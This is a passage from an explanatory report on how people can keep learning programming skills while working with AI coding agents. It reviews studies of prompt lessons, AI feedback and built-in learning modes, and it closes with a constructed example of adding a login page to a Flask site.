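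High reliability on long tasks may also come late. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord (2025), who found that METR's data fit a model in which an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. For a task of length *t* and an agent that completes half of all tasks of length *h*, the chance of success is then:

0.5^(*t*/*h*)

If *h* is 16 hours, the agent completes 80 per cent of tasks that would take a person about five hours, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Newer agents may not fit this model, because an agent that finds and repairs its own mistakes can still complete the task. If agents get good enough at this, losing the ability to debug will matter little. At present, an agent could be very useful for a day's work and still need someone who can check it.

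Even an accurate AI tool can become unavailable. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, a computer scientist warns that doctors used to AI might perform worse if a cyberattack suddenly removed it. Most programmers could wait an hour or switch to another company's agent, and those who can run a model on their own computers depend even less on any one supplier. But a programmer repairing a hospital's records system may not be able to wait. Governments can also ban a tool, as Italy did, and companies can raise its price.

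Yao adds that the loss of routine skills looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable, and that expertise matters most on problems at the limits of what AI can do. These limits keep moving, so a company can't know which skills it will need from senior developers in ten years. Training juniors will have wasted some money if agents turn out not to need expert supervision. But if agents still need it, a company that didn't train juniors won't be able to replace the missing experts quickly, because they take years to train.

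## Ways of working with AI that protect learning

Common advice for learning while working with an AI is to ask for hints, try the problem first, and read the code. Researchers have tested some of this advice in randomised experiments, but few of them measured what people could later do without the AI.

### Lessons in asking for help

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short lesson could change how beginners ask an AI for help. The study randomly assigned all 1,024 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four lessons, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage.

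The lessons promoted prompts that make an AI teach instead of answer. In an ideal prompt, the student told the AI to act as a tutor, gave their level, included the code or error message, said what they didn't understand, ruled out a full solution, and asked for a specific way of teaching, such as one hint at a time.

One group only read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. A second read comics in which a student wrote good prompts. A third chose each part of a prompt from three options, and the last group also wrote each part in their own words and got automatic feedback. In the tests, students wrote a prompt on behalf of an imaginary classmate who was stuck. The delayed test was a bonus question on the final exam about six weeks later, which students answered on paper without AI.

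| Lesson | Typical time | Gain in prompt score at once | Gain after six weeks | Final exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 min | 8 points | 6 points | 67% |
| Comics with example prompts | 3 min | 39 points | 15 points | 71% |
| Choosing the parts | 11 min | 45 points | 17 points | 69% |
| Choosing and writing the parts | 37 min | 51 points | 24 points | 71% |

Everyone scored about 24 per cent on the first test, in week 1. The lessons were in week 8, and every group got a lesson of some kind, so the small gain after the reminder may come from seven weeks of ordinary experience. The differences between the groups are firmer evidence. After six weeks, students who had written their own prompts scored 47 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for those who had read the reminder.

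But the delayed test measured how well students wrote prompts, so the course exam, which they also took without AI, is a better test of whether they learned to program. The groups' exam scores didn't differ significantly. The results make a gap of more than about eight points between any two groups unlikely, but a small benefit is still possible.

Xiao and colleagues suspect that learning depends more on how often students use the AI and on what they do after the first message. A well-written opening prompt helps little if the student then replies "Tell me the answer", as one student did in Chen and colleagues' proofs course.

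### Comments on the learner's own work

Alsaiari, Baghaei and colleagues (2025), in *Directive, Metacognitive or a Blend of Both?*, varied the AI's comments instead of the students' prompts. Over a semester, 329 students in a design and programming course wrote study materials, such as multiple-choice questions about web design, and an AI commented on their drafts. Some students got instructions, such as to replace a question's wording with a clearer version. Others got only questions to reflect on, such as whether slight rewording might help readers new to the topic. The rest got both.

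Students who got only reflective questions revised 12 per cent of their drafts, compared with 21 per cent for those who got only instructions and 28 per cent for those who got a mixture of the two. The difference between the mixture and instructions alone could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that some students thought about the questions and decided to leave their draft alone. That is possible, since the questions-only group spent about as long between feedback and submission as the others did, but they may instead not have known what to change.

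Nobody tested the students in this trial without the AI, and the finished materials were about equally good in all three groups. The trial is therefore not among the strongest evidence that the form of help affects what people can do alone, though Fan counts it as such. It does suggest that someone who asks an agent for reflective questions should also ask for a concrete pointer.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a trial where the AI gave no advice while people were doing the task. The 968 American participants each had three four-minute text conversations in which they practised comforting an AI that played a person in trouble, such as someone who had just lost a job. Between conversations, some participants got comments from an AI coach on what they had written and could ask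 it questions. Others watched two short videos, got both kinds of help, or got neither.

The coach raised people's scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55, and the two together by 1.26. People reused one of the coach's full suggested phrases in only about 1 per cent of conversations, so they weren't just repeating its words.

However, a language model scored the conversations on the same six behaviours that the coach taught. Human judges mostly agreed with its scores, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer a coached person's later conversation about two times in three. The experiment also took place in one session, so it can't show whether the skill lasted. The equivalent for a programmer would be to write a function alone, have an agent criticise it, and then write the next one without help. Nobody knows whether programmers would gain as much, partly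 because they already get some feedback when their code fails.

Ates (2026), in *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education*, did test students later and without AI, though in science writing. Ates randomly assigned 48 sections of first-year science courses to different kinds of feedback, and the final analysis included 1,176 students. In each of three rounds, students wrote a short scientific argument, got comments and revised it. GPT-5 pointed out weaknesses but didn't rewrite anything. Some students had to judge their own draft against the marking criteria before they saw its comments. The rounds ended in week 8, and in week 10 everyone wrote about a new topic under supervision. The drafts and the later test were scored on the same scale, from 4 to 16.

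| Source of comments | Improvement between drafts | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| AI | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| Own judgement, then AI | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| Own judgement, classmates, then AI | 4.3 | 12.9 |

AI comments improved drafts more than classmates' comments did, but students who had received only AI comments did no better when they worked alone. Those who had judged their own draft before seeing the AI's comments scored 1.15 points higher (0.39 SD) in the later test than those who went straight to the comments. Judging a draft also takes time and is itself practice, so Ates can't separate the benefit of the order from the benefit of the extra work. In either case, the advice for learners is to judge their own draft before reading the AI's comments.

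Evidence from two other subjects is weaker. *Beyond Access* (2026) reports that statistics students who used AI in a guided way scored 23 points higher on the last of several unaided quizzes than those who used no AI, and 16 points higher than those who used it without restrictions. The 16-point gap could be due to chance, and the researchers grouped students by how they used AI, so the guided users may have been more diligent. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), construction engineering students who used AI with prompts based on learning theory did better on open-ended questions, but not on factual recall.

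### Learning modes in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

AI companies have tried to build this kind of restraint into their products. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that OpenAI's team agrees ordinary ChatGPT tends to act as an "answer machine", and that the company introduced Study Mode partly for this reason. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes how this mode leads students through a problem with questions and hints before it gives a full answer. Gemini's Guided Learning explains a concept gradually and checks understanding with short questions, and Claude's Learning mode has a similar purpose.

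*TeachLM* (2025) points out that all three modes are ordinary models with special instructions, so they can still give the answer away. It tested each mode in dozens of conversations and found that they often did. The modes also relied on multiple-choice questions, wrote too much, and missed what a student was working on or confused about. People developing a different kind of AI tutor ran these informal tests, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

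The best evidence that a learning mode can raise unaided scores is the trial in Sierra Leone, where lessons used Guided Learning. According to Contractor and Reyes, it covered 48 classes with 1,763 pupils. But Google ran the trial, and because teachers led the lessons and the comparison was with normal teaching, the results can't show what Guided Learning adds to ordinary Gemini or how well it works for someone studying alone.

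OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that the company's own research on tools like Study Mode found "promising gains in student performance", but says that a final exam is not enough to show a learner's progress over time. No independent team appears to have tested whether people can do more alone after using one of these modes than after using the same AI without it. The Munich experiment is a reason not to assume they can, since students learned no more from a tutor that withheld solutions than from ChatGPT.

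### A course inside the coding agent

Naboulsi built a course that runs inside Claude Code and teaches people to use it. Learners work through ten modules while building something, such as a personal website or a command-line tool, or improving a project of their own.

The agent plays four teaching roles in turn. As the "Guide", it explains each concept before the learner needs it and goes through errors step by step. As the "Collaborator", it asks what the learner sees in an error message before helping. As the "Peer", it points to the documentation and lets the learner debug first. As the "Launcher" in the last module, it states a goal and steps in only after several failed attempts. David Wood considers this gradual withdrawal of help central to tutoring. Beginners spend four modules with the Guide, and advanced users only one.

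Naboulsi also had to stop the agent from teaching too fast, because it could produce thousands of words when asked to teach a module. The course files contain stop marks where the agent should wait for the learner's reply. These are only written instructions, so the agent can ignore them, though Naboulsi says it rarely does.

A small program uses keywords and reply length to track how engaged the learner seems. It counts "why does" as a question about a concept, "just do it" as answer-seeking, and a reply of fewer than 15 characters to a long message as passive acceptance. After three answer-seeking or passive messages in a row, the agent gives more help.

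Naboulsi acknowledges that these rules are crude, and one of them could be seriously misleading. A message containing "error" or "not working" counts as a productive attempt at debugging. Someone who pasted every error message into the agent could therefore be classified as an engaged learner, although the people who did this in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had the lowest quiz scores.

In a pilot, 27 software engineers from one company rated their confidence before and after the course. The average rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5. Beginners gained the most but still ended at 2.79, slightly below the middle of the scale. There was no control group, the engineers knew who had designed the course, and nobody tested what they could do. The questions covered using Claude Code, such as setting up a script that runs whenever the agent edits a file, so even a proper test of these skills wouldn't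 show whether the engineers had become better at programming without the agent.

### Habits with less evidence

Explaining a change before accepting it has the best support of the habits that programmers recommend to each other. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, this rule helped people fix a bug alone later, though the groups were small. Ahmad (2025), in *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams*, describes a similar rule in a large biology course. Students had to explain each answer and rate their confidence before GPT-4o commented. They said they kept the habit in real exams, which is encouraging but self-reported.

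One way to protect learning is to make a prediction before the agent writes any code. Osmani advises newcomers to form a hypothesis before they prompt, then read the agent's changes, ask why it made them, and predict what might fail. Kolb's theory supports this, because people can be surprised only if they expected something. Researchers don't seem to have tested prediction with coding agents. The closest evidence is Ates's finding about students who judged their own drafts first.

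Some students already try a problem themselves before asking AI for help. One Berkeley student interviewed by Harlan and colleagues usually wrote code alone and turned to AI for particular error messages and questions of style. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In Yi and colleagues' study, students who tried first tended to do better, but they had chosen to work that way. In the Berlin experiment, making students wait before they could ask an AI tutor didn't help. A short attempt is probably enough, and a complete beginner may do better studying a worked example first and then writing something similar.

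Shen and Tamkin think their control group learned more because its members had to resolve their own errors, but no experiment shows how long a person should struggle before asking for help. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for someone who understands the error message. Someone who doesn't would do better to ask what it means first and then try to fix the error.

Regular tests without AI give people practice at recalling what they know and show them whether the other habits are working. People can be poor judges of this. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, 87 per cent of participants thought they had shown good understanding of the other person's feelings, but the scoring model gave that rating in only 9 per cent of cases. Balepur and colleagues' programming students judged themselves much more accurately. An experienced developer who repeated a similar test every few months would also have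 an earlier score to compare with, which Malouf lacked when he failed his coding test.

### A constructed example: adding a login page

The following example and its times are invented. A learner knows some Python and has a small recipe website built with Flask, a Python library for websites. She wants visitors to be able to log in and edit only their own recipes.

If she delegates the job, she writes one prompt: "Add a login page to my site so that people can only edit their own recipes." The agent plans the feature, writes it and runs its tests. She logs in, edits a recipe, and is done in ten minutes.

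A learner who wants to understand how a login works starts without the agent and writes down what she thinks happens when someone clicks "Log in". Her guess is that the site finds the email address in the database, compares the password with the stored one, and remembers who the visitor is. Then she tells the agent: "I want to learn how a login works. Don't write code yet. Here is my guess. Tell me what is wrong or missing, and ask me one question about it."

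The agent tells her that the site should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is very hard to turn back into the password, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read everyone's password. The agent then asks how the site could check a password, and she works out that it can scramble the one the visitor types and compare the result with the stored hash.

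Her next prompt leaves a piece for her: "Build the form and the user table. Leave the login function empty, because I want to write it." She looks up two commands and writes this:

```python
def log_in(email, password):
    user = find_user(email)
    if check_password_hash(user.password_hash, password):
        session["user_id"] = user.id
        return True
    return False
```

It works with her own account. She predicts that an unknown email address will return `False`, but the page crashes with a message that a "NoneType" object has no "password_hash". She gives herself ten minutes to fix it alone. By printing `user`, she finds that it is `None`, Python's value for nothing, because no such user exists. Before the password check, she adds:

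```python
    if user is None:
        return False
```

Finally, she delegates the rest: "Make sure only the owner can edit a recipe, and add tests. Show me each change before you apply it." She explains each change in a sentence before accepting it. She doesn't understand why one change checks the owner on the server when the "Edit" button is already hidden from everyone else. When she asks, the agent explains that anyone could still type in the address of the edit page.

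| Step | By delegation | Minutes | With the habits | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan how the login works | Agent | 1 | Learner, corrected by agent | 10 |
| Build the form and user table | Agent | 2 | Agent | 2 |
| Write and fix the login function | Agent | 1 | Learner | 16 |
| Restrict editing and write tests | Agent | 3 | Agent | 3 |
| Explain the changes | Nobody | 0 | Learner | 11 |
| Try the finished page | Learner | 3 | Learner | 3 |
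| Total | | 10 | | 45 |

The next day, she closes the agent and the project and takes five minutes to answer three questions on paper:

1. What does the site store instead of a password, and why?
2. What should happen if a visitor who isn't logged in types the address of an edit page?
3. Write the login function again, including what it does with an unknown email address.

After delegating, she would probably have trouble with all three questions, because she has never had to think about them. After the longer session, she has at least worked through each answer once. She should also try the questions before she starts, because she might already know the answers, and then passing afterward wouldn't prove that the session taught her. Writing a login for a different site a few weeks later would be a harder and better test.

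### The cost in time, and when to delegate

The longer session takes four and a half times as long, which few people would accept for every feature. The extra time may be smaller in practice. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, explaining the AI's code took less than half the time the AI saved. Learners can also save time by applying the habits to only one part of a project, as the learner in the example did when she left the form to the agent.

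People often skip such steps even when they take little effort. Osmani thinks that some don't know they can ask an agent to teach them as it builds, while others feel pressure to finish quickly. He adds that nothing prompts them to stop and think when everything works the first time.

Making the steps optional therefore seems a mistake. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), students who could ask for AI help with their drafts asked for it on only 1 per cent of them. When the workflow instead presented suggestions to select, students selected some for 63 per cent of drafts and edited 29 per cent of drafts after reading the comments. A programmer can do something similar by writing the rules into the file that an agent reads at the start of each session. Robin Moffatt did this, although he still had to remind Claude of the rules.

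Required steps can also fail, because a learner can have the AI do them, as Pinto and colleagues' students did with most of their specifications. Likewise, a learner who pastes in an explanation the agent wrote skips the thinking the step was meant to require. The steps work best for someone who wants the skill or expects to need it without the AI.

Delegation is the sensible choice when someone already has the skill, or doesn't want it, and can tell whether the result is good enough. A developer who has written twenty login pages gains little from predicting how the next one will work. A shop owner who needs a spreadsheet sorted once can check the result by looking at it. Moffatt made this choice when he left his Dagster code to Claude.

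Delegating to an agent is harder to justify when a mistake would be serious and the person couldn't spot it. But a beginner's login code for a site with paying customers may be less safe than the agent's, so someone with experience should check that code, whoever wrote it.

Beginners also may not know which parts are worth learning. The woman who built the bathroom app, for example, didn't know it lacked data protection. Osmani suggests asking the agent, during the work or at the end, what a junior developer should learn from it. The agent's answer won't teach those things by itself, but it can help a beginner choose which part of the next project to write by hand.
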